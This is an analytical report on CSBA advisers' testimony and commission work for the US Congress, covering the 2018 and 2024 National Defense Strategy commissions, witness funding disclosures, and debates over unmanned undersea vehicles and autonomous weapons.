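# What leaders of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments told the US Congress about defense strategy, unmanned systems and innovation

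## The think tank, the four advisers and how Congress takes outside advice

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a Washington think tank that studies US defense strategy, the defense budget and how future wars are likely to be fought. Its senior people have advised Congress since the 1990s. Some sat on commissions that review the Pentagon's strategy, and some testified to the House and Senate armed services committees, which oversee the military and write the annual defense authorization act. Four of these advisers are Andrew Krepinevich, Thomas Mahnken, Bryan Clark and Mark Gunzinger. They dealt mostly with the forces the United States would need against a strong rival such as China, including unmanned systems (vehicles with no person aboard).

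### How CSBA began and how it works

CSBA grew out of the Defense Budget Project, which started in 1983 and analyzed the Reagan administration's military build-up. Krepinevich turned the project into CSBA in 1995, according to CSBA's own history, and added strategy and future warfare to its budget work. He had served in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and the office's founding director, Andrew Marshall, strongly influenced the new think tank.

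Net assessment means comparing rival militaries over a long period. Analysts look at each side's organization and habits as well as its weapons and spending, to find where one side has an advantage that the other cannot easily copy. According to CSBA's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), its studies look 20 to 30 years ahead and take account of how bureaucracies influence policy. In his 1992 study for Marshall's office, Krepinevich examined how precision weapons, stealth and sensors were changing war. The office and CSBA later worried that this line of work overemphasized hardware, and moved to a broader idea, the "revolution in military affairs", in which new technology matters only once armed forces reorganize and fight differently.

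After the Budget Control Act of 2011 limited defense spending, CSBA built the Strategic Choices Tool, a web program in which users add and cut forces and see what each choice costs. Users can also try out different divisions of labor between the United States and its allies. CSBA's *The Future of National Security* calls the tool the hallmark of the think tank's budget work.

CSBA's wargames are mostly seminars in which officers and specialists talk through a scenario and its complications, while the organizers look for assumptions that fail and weapons that are missing or too few. These games can show what well-informed people would try, but they are weak evidence about who would win. In the mid-2000s, they suggested that American bases and surface ships in the western Pacific were vulnerable. CSBA responded with an operational concept called AirSea Battle. An operational concept describes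 in detail how forces would fight a particular campaign, and therefore what weapons and money they would need. In AirSea Battle, the Navy and Air Force would withstand a first Chinese attack, blind China's sensors and command networks, suppress its long-range missiles, and then settle into a distant blockade. Gunzinger and Krepinevich wrote the 2010 version with two others.

### The four advisers

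Krepinevich led CSBA until 2016. Mahnken succeeded him and still holds the post: CSBA (2026) named him as president and chief executive in July, when it announced that Phil Davidson, a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific from 2018 to 2021, would chair its board. Mahnken has written several books on military innovation and spent 24 years as a Navy reserve officer. From 2006 to 2009 he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for policy planning. In that period, according to CSBA's *Thomas G. Mahnken*, he helped to write the 2008 National Defense Strategy, an earlier edition of the document he would later review for Congress. (The National Defense Strategy is the Pentagon's statement, required by Congress, of its priorities and of how it will meet them.)

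Clark was a senior fellow at CSBA from 2013 to 2019. A former submariner, he retired from the Navy in 2008 and then worked for the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. Hudson Institute's *Bryan Clark* records that at CSBA he led studies of new technology for the Office of Net Assessment and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He now directs a defense technology center at Hudson, another Washington think tank.

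Gunzinger wrote about air warfare, missile defense and nuclear forces for CSBA, which published his studies from 2010 to 2019. He testified for CSBA before the House in September 2015. By December 2023 he and Krepinevich were testifying for other institutes, so their later testimony should not count as CSBA's view.

### Commissions and hearings

Congress creates a commission by statute. For the 2018 commission on the National Defense Strategy, the chairman and the senior opposition member of each armed services committee chose three people apiece, for a total of twelve. Commissioners can see classified material, they work for months, and they try to agree on a single report. Agreement across party lines gives the report weight, but it also favors recommendations that everyone can sign, which tend to be broad.

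CSBA people have long taken part in this process. Krepinevich was a member of the 1997 National Defense Panel. Mahnken worked on the staff of the 2010 independent panel on the Quadrennial Defense Review (the strategy document that the National Defense Strategy replaced) and of the 2014 National Defense Panel. He then became a member of both the 2018 and 2024 commissions. Eric Edelman, CSBA's counselor, co-chaired the 2018 commission, and a U.S. Senate transcript names him as vice chair of the 2024 commission.

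A hearing is much smaller, with a few invited witnesses, and usually lasts a morning or an afternoon. Under the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), a witness files a written statement at least 48 hours ahead and gives only a brief summary aloud. Each member then has five minutes for questions and answers. Hearings are open unless members vote to close them, for instance to protect national security, so outside witnesses normally testify in public and rely on public information. The written statements contain the detail, and when Clark testified on undersea warfare in October 2015, the subcommittee chairman, Randy Forbes, urged colleagues to read them in full. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Game Changers* (2016), also includes questions that two members sent in afterwards.

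Testimony is a better guide than a commission report to what a person thinks, because a witness speaks for himself or his employer and doesn't have to compromise with anyone. But the choice of witnesses can limit the range of views. At a December 2014 hearing on Pentagon technology strategy, Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security, another defense think tank, told members that if they called "a bunch of defense nerds like us", the witnesses would basically agree with one another. He suggested inviting regional specialists from the Pentagon and the State Department. Some panels are broader. When Krepinevich appeared before a U.S. Senate committee as CSBA's president, the other witnesses included Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a smaller military role abroad.

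Advice from commissions and witnesses does not bind Congress or the Pentagon, and it takes effect only if someone writes it into a law, a budget or a plan. Representative Colleen Hanabusa of Hawaii complained at the 2014 hearing that Congress sets policy by what it buys. Members had to approve the forces of 2020 while experts were still telling them that nobody knew how those forces would fight.

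### Who pays, and what witnesses must disclose

CSBA publishes a list of its sponsors from the past five years, but not the amounts they gave. The list includes Pentagon offices, military services, foundations, allied governments such as Japan, Australia and Taiwan, and many arms makers, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It also includes General Atomics, which builds the Predator and Reaper drones, and Saronic Technologies, which builds autonomous boats. CSBA therefore recommends unmanned systems while taking money from companies that sell them. This does not show that the money changed any recommendation, but a legislator would reasonably want to know the amounts.

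House disclosure forms show some of CSBA's funding. House rules require witnesses from outside government to declare certain funds that they or their organizations have received, which in 2013 meant federal contracts and grants. That year James Thomas, testifying for CSBA, reported about $6.2 million in federal contracts for fiscal years 2011 to 2013 on the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses Concerning Federal Contract and Grant Information* (2013). Of that, $5.3 million came from the Office of Net Assessment.

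By 2015 the rule also covered payments from foreign governments. Gunzinger listed federal contracts totaling about $5.5 million from 2013 to September 2015 on the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses* (2015). About four-fifths of the money again came from the Office of Net Assessment. DARPA had paid about $428,000 for two studies, one on competition between "battle networks", the linked sensors, weapons and command posts of modern forces. Gunzinger also listed $370,000 from Japan, mainly for an annual planning seminar, and $125,000 from the United Arab Emirates for regional security workshops.

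Based on these figures, CSBA looks more like a research contractor to one Pentagon office than an advocate for the arms industry. That office buys studies, not weapons, so the conflict of interest seems milder than the sponsor list might suggest. But the comparison is incomplete because neither form covered corporate funding.

The committee later closed part of this gap. On its 2021 form, it asks witnesses about directorships and similar ties over the previous 36 months, and about payments from any public or private body with a material interest in the hearing's subject. Clark, by then at Hudson, reported on the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses* (2021) that Lockheed Martin had given Hudson $220,000 in general support from 2018 to 2020. BAE Systems, another arms maker, had paid $55,480 toward the center he directs. The hearing was about military use of the electromagnetic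 spectrum, and Hudson also held a Pentagon contract on electromagnetic warfare strategy, worth about $113,000 over two years.

What witnesses disclose still depends on what they consider related to the hearing. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* that some think-tank witnesses read "related" very narrowly; the Atlantic Council experts whose forms it reviewed had listed no foreign funding. CSBA seems to have read it broadly in 2015, since Gunzinger's form includes even a fellowship program for officers. Sludge (2021), a news outlet that covers money in politics, reported that the House had not posted the form of Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense and a Raytheon board member, who testified in September 2020 on artificial intelligence and national security. New House rules in 2021 called for posting forms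 24 hours before a hearing, but they do not apply to the Senate.

### Anti-access weapons and the Third Offset Strategy

In 2003 Work, Krepinevich and Barry Watts published a CSBA study of anti-access and area-denial, the defense planners' term for missiles, sensors and other means of keeping an opponent's forces out of a region or hampering them inside it. China was only beginning to build such forces, and few specialists agreed that they posed a serious problem. In 2014 Work was deputy secretary of defense, and he gave the name Third Offset Strategy to the Pentagon's effort to regain a military lead through new technology.

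Brimley explained why the strategy was called the third at the December 2014 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2015). An offset makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to compensate for its smaller armies in Europe, until the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity. From the 1970s it relied on guided weapons, stealth and computer networks. A guided missile corrects its own course, so it can be as accurate at long range as at short range. This lets a small force do the work of a large one. By 2014 the second advantage was shrinking because other countries had guided weapons too.

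Robert Martinage, a CSBA senior fellow, told the same hearing that airfields and ports near the enemy were open to attack. He said carriers and other large ships were becoming easier to find and hit far from the enemy's coast, modern air defenses could shoot down non-stealth aircraft, and satellites were no longer safe. He thought buying more of the same forces, or matching China missile for missile, would be futile and too expensive.

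The case for unmanned systems follows from the first two of these problems. If bases and carriers must stay farther back, aircraft have to fly farther and stay in the air longer, which tires their crews. Martinage argued that unmanned aircraft offered very long endurance and cost less over their lifetimes than crewed ones. He also argued that unmanned undersea vehicles could extend the reach of the Navy's remaining submarines as older ones retired, taking with them over 60 percent of its undersea payload capacity. Brimley thought the Navy's planned carrier-based drone would be an early test of whether the Pentagon was serious.

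Other witnesses were more cautious. Andrew Hunter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies did not want the strategy to be a list of particular aircraft and ships, and warned against designing it only for the most demanding wars. David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation said it was too early to assign roles to particular forces because the military had not yet worked out how it would fight. The hearing also covered the danger of cost imposition, which means forcing a rival to spend heavily on defense instead of trying to destroy its forces. A country that buys many expensive, stealthy long-range aircraft in response to cheaper missiles may be doing what its rival wants.

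Martinage's warning about satellites complicates the case for drones, because an unmanned aircraft is not necessarily autonomous. An autonomous machine can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. A Predator is flown by a pilot on the ground, often through a satellite link. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot can no longer direct the aircraft, and it typically follows a preset route. An autonomous aircraft could keep searching for its target, change course around a radar and decide when to turn back without the link, whether or not it was also allowed to decide to fire.

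The difference was directly relevant to what Congress was buying. Representative Mike Coffman asked in 2014 whether the Air Force's next bomber needed a crew, given the argument that people aboard could finish a mission after the enemy cut communications. Ochmanek replied that adding a crew cost fairly little and that the Pentagon had specified a bomber able to fly with or without one. He said that whether it could fly without a crew would depend heavily on confidence in the communication link. Both men assumed that an uncrewed bomber would be remotely piloted, and neither raised the possibility that software might complete the mission by itself.

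## The 2018 and 2024 commissions on the National Defense Strategy

Congress created the first of these commissions in the defense authorization act for 2017. It told the members to review the National Defense Strategy, including its assumptions and risks, and to independently assess threats, forces and budgets. Congress set aside $5 million for the work and asked for a report by December 1, 2017. The Pentagon did not finish the strategy until January 2018, so the commission reported in November 2018. By then it had held nine plenary meetings and heard from dozens of officials, officers, allied diplomats and outside experts. The members read some classified material but published an unclassified report, the National Defense Strategy Commission's *Providing for the Common Defense*.

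The 2018 commission endorsed the strategy's main choice, to put competition with China and Russia ahead of counterterrorism, but doubted that the Pentagon knew how to carry it out. It warned that the United States might struggle to win a war against either country, and might lose. It said the country needed new operational concepts, which did not appear to exist, and asked Congress to raise the base defense budget by an average of 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation.

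### The members and their ties to CSBA

Four of the twelve members had ties to CSBA, according to the biographies in the report. They were Mahnken, Krepinevich, Edelman and Jack Keane, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the Army who sat on CSBA's board. Republicans chose six members, including all four of these. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate committee, picked Mahnken and Keane, according to CSBA's *Commission on National Defense Strategy*. Mac Thornberry, the House chairman, picked Krepinevich and Edelman.

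It is hard to tell how much Mahnken influenced the commission's report. CSBA had pressed some of its themes for years, including the need for operational concepts and for imposing costs on China and Russia, but many other defense specialists held the same views. The co-chairs wrote that not every member agreed with every word, and the text does not show which passages Mahnken wrote or argued for.

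Mahnken discussed the commission in May 2019 at a forum on Capitol Hill with Kathleen Hicks, a fellow commissioner appointed by a Democrat. In the transcript from the Mitchell Institute (2019), an aerospace think tank, he explained why the commission had published a list of "operational challenges", the main military problems that the Pentagon should solve. The strategy contained such a list, but Secretary of Defense James Mattis had classified it. The commission wanted a public list to focus the Pentagon's efforts and let outsiders judge them. Mahnken added that the Pentagon accepted the need for new operational concepts, but he had not seen much progress.

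Mahnken's other main concern was analysis. Three Pentagon offices had traditionally worked together to check whether the planned forces could carry out the strategy. They dealt with policy, with costs and effectiveness, and with the needs of the services. Mahnken said that budget cuts and changes in civil-military relations, among other causes, had upset the balance between them. If the Pentagon could not show why it needed a certain number of submarines, he said, it should not be surprised when Congress bought two fewer. Hicks agreed, and called the Pentagon a "joint analytic paper tiger". In her view it was good at estimating a single weapon's cost and performance, but poor at comparing investments across the services. Neither mentioned AI or unmanned systems, but the organizers had asked them to concentrate on nuclear weapons and missile defense.

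### Research spending and acquisition risk

The 2018 commission began its case on innovation by comparing research spending. In 1996, the United States spent $8.21 on research and development for every dollar China and Russia spent together, but twenty years later it spent only $1.06.

These figures appear to cover all national research, civilian as well as military, so they do not show that the American lead in military research had almost vanished. The commission also adjusted them for purchasing power, which raises China's total because many things cost less there. The adjustment is reasonable for engineers' salaries, but less so for imported equipment. Even so, the change over twenty years is far too large for it to explain.

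National totals for research spending were relevant because American companies were spending much more on research than the federal government, and the Pentagon had trouble getting hold of the results. China's government worked closely with its companies and was funding AI and synthetic biology generously. The members also reported that the United States had lost roughly 17,000 prime defense vendors since 2011, which they blamed on inadequate and unpredictable defense budgets. They wanted the Pentagon to use more commercial technology and build relationships with firms that had been reluctant to work with it. They also asked the government to consider cutting some economic ties with China so that American weapons would not depend on Chinese parts.

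The commission's most distinctive argument was that the Pentagon, because of how it buys weapons, was getting small improvements when it needed large ones. The Pentagon judges a program successful if it stays within the schedule and budget set at the very start. Most major programs were roughly meeting this standard. The commission took that as a possible sign of trouble, because if planners can accurately predict a weapon's cost before anyone has developed it, the weapon probably contains little that is new.

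As a remedy, the commission proposed a small category of pilot programs that would pursue technological breakthroughs and openly accept the cost and risk. Congress would give these programs special purchasing authorities and waivers from the Nunn-McCurdy rules, which require the Pentagon to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises past set limits. A large enough overrun can end the program, so managers have good reason to choose technology that already works. A waiver would remove some of this pressure, though the commission stressed that it was not proposing to reform the whole system.

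The commission's diagnosis is plausible, but its proposal lacks detail. It did not name any candidate programs or say how much money the pilot programs should put at risk. It also did not explain how Congress would tell a useful failure from a badly run program, the problem the cost rules exist to address. The members acknowledged that the F-35 fighter and the new aircraft carrier, which both took large risks without a waiver, still needed aggressive oversight.

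The members also saw that invention was only part of the problem. Military units were receiving more prototypes, and often kept them because the regular programs offered nothing that did the same job. But too many came without training, maintenance or links to existing equipment. A unit might receive a new drone, for example, and a year later have no spare parts or trained operators for it.

### Autonomous weapons and the forces the commission wanted

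The same chapter contains the commission's only discussion of policy on autonomous weapons, in a paragraph of three sentences. The members wrote that lethal autonomous weapons, AI and "biological applications" needed intensive attention and investment. They then gave policymakers four options:

- pursue the technologies without limit
- develop them for use in some future contingency
- seek arms control agreements
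- perhaps seek a global ban on particular technologies

They did not choose among these, and the executive summary leaves the subject out.

A government could combine these options by developing an autonomous weapon, holding it in reserve and negotiating limits on it at the same time, partly so that it had something to trade. The three technologies also raise different problems. AI has countless civilian uses, so banning it outright would make little sense, but a ban on one kind of weapon is at least conceivable. Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on autonomous weapons, because an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. The commission discussed none of these issues, nor did it define a lethal autonomous weapon or say when a person should have to approve an attack.

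The paragraph leans toward development, whatever policymakers decide about limits, because it begins by calling for investment. The twelve commissioners, who came from both parties, may have found it hard to agree on anything more specific, but the report records no disagreement on the point. Or they may have given the subject little time.

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss limits on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has met there since 2017. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, so a global ban looks unlikely.

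The 2018 commission wanted more submarines and transport ships for the Navy. For the Air Force, it wanted more stealthy long-range fighters and bombers, tankers and transport aircraft, and above all more "platforms" for intelligence and surveillance. Some of those platforms could be drones, but the commission did not say so, and it did not ask for any unmanned system by name. It mentioned autonomous systems mainly to play down their near-term importance, arguing that even if AI and autonomy eventually changed warfare, the size of the conventional force would still matter greatly in the near and medium term.

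In 2014 CSBA's Martinage recommended unmanned undersea vehicles to Congress as the submarine fleet shrank. The 2018 commission, which had four CSBA-linked members, saw the same shortage of submarines but recommended more of them. This difference is some evidence that CSBA did not write its own program into the commission's report.

### Krepinevich's separate views and the dispute over cost

Krepinevich signed the report but added four pages of his own. He agreed that the Pentagon should declassify its operational challenges, but he objected that most of the seven on the commission's list were not challenges.

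Krepinevich defined an operational challenge as a real problem that an adversary poses at the level of a campaign. One item on the commission's list called for a network to connect the command, communications and surveillance systems of all the services, to support the "warfare of the future". Krepinevich pointed out that this was a capability, which the commission had not tied to any particular problem. Other items called for protecting space and information systems, but the commission did not explain why these deserved more attention than warships or army brigades. He noted that the list was almost identical to one the Pentagon had published in 2001, when the United States had no major military rival and no specific adversary to plan against.

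Krepinevich offered five challenges instead:

- defending the United States and its treaty allies from strategic attack, including nuclear and cyber attack
- defending US interests in the Indo-Pacific, especially along the island chain nearest China, from Chinese aggression
- defending US interests in Europe from Russian aggression
- defending US interests in the Persian Gulf
- keeping open the routes that link the United States to distant theaters and trading partners

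His version is more practical because a planner who knows the enemy and the place can estimate distances, count the missiles within range and ask which forces would survive. But "defending US interests in Europe" is still so broad that planners would have to break it down a good deal before they could use it to decide what to buy. Krepinevich called his list suggestive and said the commission lacked the resources for the analysis needed to rank the challenges.

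Krepinevich's second, more damaging objection was that the commission had criticized the Pentagon for failing to connect its spending to its strategy, then recommended submarines, air defenses, armored brigades and much else with hardly any analysis of its own. He found this "startling". He wrote that the commission had not shown why these forces deserved priority, beyond the obvious point that more forces are better than fewer.

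The rest of the commission had already partly conceded this. It introduced its force priorities by saying that it "lacked the means to perform the sustained analysis" it wanted from the Pentagon. It had relied instead on conversations with senior officials and outside experts, briefings about wargames, and its members' own experience. Hicks had overseen war planning at the Pentagon, and Christine Fox had run its office for evaluating programs. Still, Congress should read the list as informed opinion. The commission published no comparison of, say, a submarine and a group of unmanned undersea vehicles doing the same job, so its silence on unmanned systems does not mean it found crewed ones better.

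Grundman Advisory's *The Trillion Dollar Defense Strategy* (2018) praised the commission's diagnosis but criticized its call for more money, which it estimated would raise annual defense budgets by $200 billion to $300 billion over five years. The essay argued that this much extra money would let the Pentagon avoid the hard choices the commission itself was asking for. It favored the discipline of holding spending near its current level, which after inflation was already higher than in any year of the Cold War.

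The commission gave Congress the alternative of scaling back the strategy if lawmakers would not fund it. Hicks said in 2019 that the budget finding had been the most controversial one for the Democratic appointees. They accepted it as a judgment about what the Pentagon's own plan would cost, not as a forecast that budgets could keep rising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating DOD Strategy* (2019), the commission prepared no precise cost estimate for its proposals, and some observers doubted that the country faced a national security "crisis" at all. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless planned to use the commission's report as a "blueprint" for overseeing the Pentagon.

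### The 2024 commission

Congress set up a second commission to review the next strategy, which the Pentagon released in 2022. The commission had eight members, chaired by former congresswoman Jane Harman, and published its unanimous conclusions in July 2024. Four members had also served on the 2018 commission: Edelman, Keane, Mahnken and Roger Zakheim, a former Pentagon official. The first three had held CSBA posts during the earlier review. Krepinevich was not a member this time.

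The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) found that the situation had worsened since 2018 and that the government had not adopted many of the earlier recommendations. It treated the 3 to 5 percent budget growth as a minimum for 2025, with larger increases to follow. It said higher taxes and changes to entitlement programs should accompany the extra spending.

The two commissions differed most clearly on autonomy. The 2018 commission wrote that AI and autonomous systems might "eventually" change warfare. The 2024 commission wrote that these technologies "are fundamentally changing modern warfare" and that new operational concepts had to include them. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the shift. The 2024 members wrote that it had shown how vulnerable large warships were to sea drones and antiship missiles. They wanted a larger American presence on the ground in Ukraine,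 to learn from the war and test new technology there.

This time the members asked for unmanned systems in some detail. They wanted the Navy to buy more unmanned aircraft, boats and undersea vehicles, and to work out how to use them with its crewed ships. Task Force 59, a small Navy unit in the Middle East, had already shown what such vehicles could do, but the members questioned whether the rest of the Navy had embraced them. They backed the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. They also wanted the Air Force to have more aircraft it could accept losing, and more that could operate without runways, since an enemy would attack its air bases. They said the Army needed better defenses against drones.

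The report also described drones as a cost problem. US forces protecting Red Sea shipping from Houthi attacks routinely fired munitions that cost far more than the targets they destroyed, an example of cost imposition working against the United States. The members asked for cheaper munitions and saw particular long-term promise in lasers and other directed-energy weapons, which do not use up a missile with each shot.

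The two commissions also differed on how the Pentagon should get new technology. The 2018 pilot programs were for long, risky projects that only a government would pay for. The 2024 commission put more emphasis on technology that already existed. The private sector led in 11 of the 14 technologies that the Pentagon considered critical, and the commission concluded that in those fields the Pentagon should concentrate on adopting and adapting what companies had developed. Yet venture-backed firms won less than 1 percent of the $411 billion in defense contracts awarded in fiscal year 2023.

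The 2024 commission wanted the Pentagon to describe the military problem and let companies propose solutions, instead of writing detailed specifications. Common technical standards would let the military upgrade a machine's software without replacing the machine. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to be more willing to cancel failing programs early. The 2018 proposal had asked Congress to tolerate risk but did not say when to cancel a program.

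The members' main example of how to buy autonomous systems quickly was Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of them within 18 to 24 months by bypassing the usual planning and purchasing process. Hicks, by then deputy secretary of defense, led it, so four of the commissioners were praising a former colleague's work. The members praised Replicator before its deadline, so they were endorsing its method, not its results. They recognized one weakness, which was that it depended on constant attention from the Pentagon's most senior leaders. They asked the Pentagon to record the lessons so that later efforts could succeed without that attention.

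In 2018 the commission's members could not find the operational concepts they wanted. By 2024 the Pentagon had a Joint Warfighting Concept, already in its third version, but that year's commission found little evidence that it influenced how the services trained or equipped their forces. The 2024 report's passage on this cites a study that Mahnken co-wrote, one of the few places where his own work is visible in either report.

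Krepinevich's objection about analysis also applies to the second report. The commission said it lacked the resources for a comprehensive analysis of the force, and then made recommendations for each service. It gave no numbers for the unmanned vehicles it wanted and did not compare them with crewed alternatives. In its chapters on innovation and forces, it did not say which decisions software should make or how commanders would control large numbers of autonomous weapons. It also did not return in those chapters to the choice between unlimited development, arms control and a ban, which the first commission had left open.

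## Clark and Gunzinger on unmanned vehicles, networked weapons and bombers

The 2024 commission asked for more unmanned vehicles but said little about how they would fight alongside crewed forces. Clark had described this in detail for undersea warfare when he testified to the House seapower subcommittee on October 27, 2015. The other witness was Michael Connor, a retired vice admiral and Clark's former boss, who had commanded the submarine force until that year. At the time, the Navy could meet only 65 percent of commanders' requests for submarines, and it expected its attack submarine fleet to shrink from 53 to 41 by 2030.

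### Quieter submarines and new ways to find them

Navies have mostly found submarines by listening for them with passive sonar. This works only while a submarine's noise stands out from the background noise of the sea. Sound fades with distance, so a quieter submarine must be closer to be heard. A longer row of underwater microphones helps, but a ship can carry or tow only so much. In written answers that the House Armed Services Committee printed with the transcript, Clark told members that passive sonar generally could not detect an enemy submarine beyond the range of the submarine's antiship missiles. A surface ship might therefore have no warning before an attack.

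Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so silencing a submarine's machinery does not hide it. Clark expected low-frequency active sonar to become more important because it has a longer range, although it locates targets less precisely. Faster computers, which other countries could also buy, were improving its precision. American submarines near an enemy's coast would then be in more danger and would need jammers and decoys against sonar, as aircraft do against radar.

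Clark did not think the oceans would become transparent, and he expected the American advantage to last for some time. He based his forecast on physics, the spread of computing power and foreign research in technical journals. He gave no detection ranges for Chinese or Russian sonar, so members could not judge from the open hearing how soon the danger would arrive.

### Submarines as hosts for other vehicles

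A week after the House hearing, Clark (2015) compared existing submarines to fighter aircraft, which go into danger themselves, in his statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Future of Warfare*. He thought future submarines would work more like aircraft carriers, staying farther from the enemy's coast while unmanned vehicles did the most dangerous work close in.

He described vehicles of very different sizes. The smallest would be less than six inches across and three to four feet long, and cheap enough to send out in swarms and lose. A larger type, built partly from torpedo components, would fit a torpedo tube and carry out long-range surveillance or attacks. The largest would leave from shore or a big ship, travel more than 1,000 miles and stay out for six months or more. They would carry mines, sensors and communication relays to the seabed, and could take over surveillance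 missions that would otherwise occupy a submarine for months.

Clark called this a family of systems, and he expected its main benefit to be cost imposition. Because submarines are so hard to find and destroy, he thought each side would instead try to keep the other on the defensive. A few American submarines and vehicles, spread out near an enemy's coast, could force the enemy to search a large area. Connor made a similar argument for long-range antiship missiles on submarines. Enemy ships would have to keep their air-defense radars on whenever a submarine might be within range, making them easier to track. The ships would also have to carry more defensive weapons and fewer offensive ones.

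Clark's historical example is less reassuring for the United States. He recalled that in the Second World War, aggressive hunting with active sonar kept diesel submarines from attacking shipping, even when the hunters sank nothing. Nuclear submarines should be harder to suppress because they are faster and can stay underwater far longer, but the example still shows that a submarine force can lose much of its value without losing many boats. Clark also warned that other countries could use cheap undersea vehicles against American ships and cables. These vehicles are small, often plastic, and return a weak sonar echo, and he said the Navy had done little work on stopping them.

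Connor told the subcommittee that the new vehicles and weapons were "not standalone". They depended on submarines better than the enemy's, because a submarine the enemy cannot find can approach, launch its vehicles and strike without warning. His written statement, *Testimony of Vice Admiral (retired) Michael J. Connor* (Connor, 2015), therefore put the best possible submarines first.

He was still enthusiastic about unmanned vehicles, and wanted them to do most of the searching and to be cheap enough that losing one would not be a crisis. When Representative Rob Wittman asked about buying diesel submarines at half the price of nuclear ones, Connor replied that capable unmanned vehicles could do much of the diesel boats' work. Clark agreed that submarines came first, and his own recommendations began with sustaining and expanding the submarine force.

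### The limits of communication, power and autonomy

Water blocks most radio signals. Clark wrote that the frequencies most used by US forces travel only a few feet through it. A laser or LED link reaches a few hundred yards and carries data about as fast as a slow internet connection. Low-frequency sound can carry a message about 100 miles, but at less than 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than two hours to send.

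Underwater there is usually no good communications link, so an enemy has little to jam, but a pilot ashore also cannot steer a distant vehicle as an Air Force pilot steers a Predator. Clark concluded that undersea vehicles would therefore have to be largely autonomous.

Clark noted that submarines and undersea vehicles stay below about 15 knots when they need to be quiet. At that speed a submarine covers about 1.25 nautical miles in five minutes, so a position report that takes a few minutes to arrive may still be useful.

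Batteries limit how long the vehicles can stay out. Clark suggested stations on the seabed where vehicles could recharge and leave messages. Other vehicles, which he called "data mules", would carry the stored data away and recharge the stations. An enemy could look for and remove these stations, and Clark expected a contest over who could better install and clear equipment on the seabed.

By 2015 some undersea vehicles could choose from a list of tasks and change tasks when they received new information. They could travel to a set location, avoid ships and debris, survey the bottom or lay mines. Clark said the main obstacle to using them for attacks was poor information from their sensors. A vehicle that must identify its target with high confidence will often miss chances to attack.

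Representative Mike Conaway asked why the Navy could not arm undersea vehicles, given that the Air Force had long armed its drones. Connor replied that undersea vehicles often lack the constant link to a person that Air Force drones normally have. He said policymakers would have to decide when a computer could use lethal force on its own. Clark added that the vehicle's sensors would be imperfect. Conaway objected that a submarine crew has the same problem, since nobody looks out of a porthole. Clark agreed but said a submarine commander is accountable for acting on uncertain information, and a machine cannot be.

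Conaway had a good point. If the crew and the vehicle both have poor information, Clark's only argument for keeping a person in charge is accountability. But the Navy could also hold someone accountable for launching an autonomous vehicle and setting its rules. It already does something like this with mines, which explode without anyone approving each target. Clark wanted undersea vehicles to lay mines or serve as mines. He may have thought a minefield was easier to justify because a commander chooses its location in advance, but he did not explain the distinction.

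He proposed having the vehicle report what it found to a nearby submarine, whose commander would decide whether to attack. This keeps a person responsible, but the submarine must stay fairly close, and keeping it away was much of the reason for using the vehicle.

When Representative James Langevin asked the witnesses where they would spend their next dollar, Clark chose the undersea communication network. Connor would have started with machine learning, the most direct recommendation on AI that either man made at the hearing. People had traditionally reviewed the sound from each sensor, but they could not do this for large numbers of cheap sensors. Earlier attempts at automatic classification had failed, he wrote, but newer software could learn what its surroundings normally sounded like and notice changes.

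### Networked weapons and "watering all the flowers"

In his Senate statement, Clark applied similar ideas to air attack. Air defenses can shoot down some incoming missiles, so an attacker may need to fire many at each important target. If each missile has a fixed target, the attacker has to guess beforehand how many will get through. Clark described small, cheap weapons that would find and classify targets in flight and share information. If the defenders destroyed some, the rest could divide up the remaining targets, so the attacker would need fewer spares for each target.

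A weapon that classifies targets in flight has to act on uncertain information, like Clark's undersea vehicle. But in his Senate statement, Clark did not say who would approve an attack or what the weapon should do when its classification is uncertain.

The Air Force tested the idea in 2020 and 2021 in its Golden Horde program. In the first test, a software loading error kept the bombs from carrying out the plan they had computed together. Later tests, with four and then six bombs, went better. The bombs chose among actions that people had approved in advance, which is one answer to the question Clark left open. The Air Force then moved the work largely into simulation and did not buy the bombs for regular use.

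Clark also recommended "intelligent" electronic warfare systems. An ordinary jammer works best against a radar whose signals its designers already know. Clark wanted systems that could also recognize unfamiliar threats, then manage friendly radars, radios and jammers fast enough to stay ahead of the enemy's decisions. He said developers were already working on them, but gave no test results. Autonomy is probably easier to use here than in missile launches because a mistake would usually do less harm, though Clark's statement did not make that comparison.

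Clark's main complaint was that the Pentagon was "watering all the flowers", or funding many promising technologies without choosing among them. Earlier offset strategies had put large sums into the technology for a few operational concepts. Clark thought the Third Offset Strategy covered a wide range of technologies but had no operational concepts and little new money behind it. Wargames had not yet changed what the Pentagon bought.

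He had made the same charge about undersea systems the week before, saying that managers of large shipbuilding programs had little time for small projects and so rarely canceled any. According to *Seeking Game Changers in the Underwater World* (Cavas, 2015), Clark wanted the Navy's undersea warfare organizations to take charge of all undersea vehicles once they left research and development. Connor disagreed. He thought the existing communities of submariners, aviators and surface sailors worked well enough, and that the Navy needed a change of attitude more than a reorganization.

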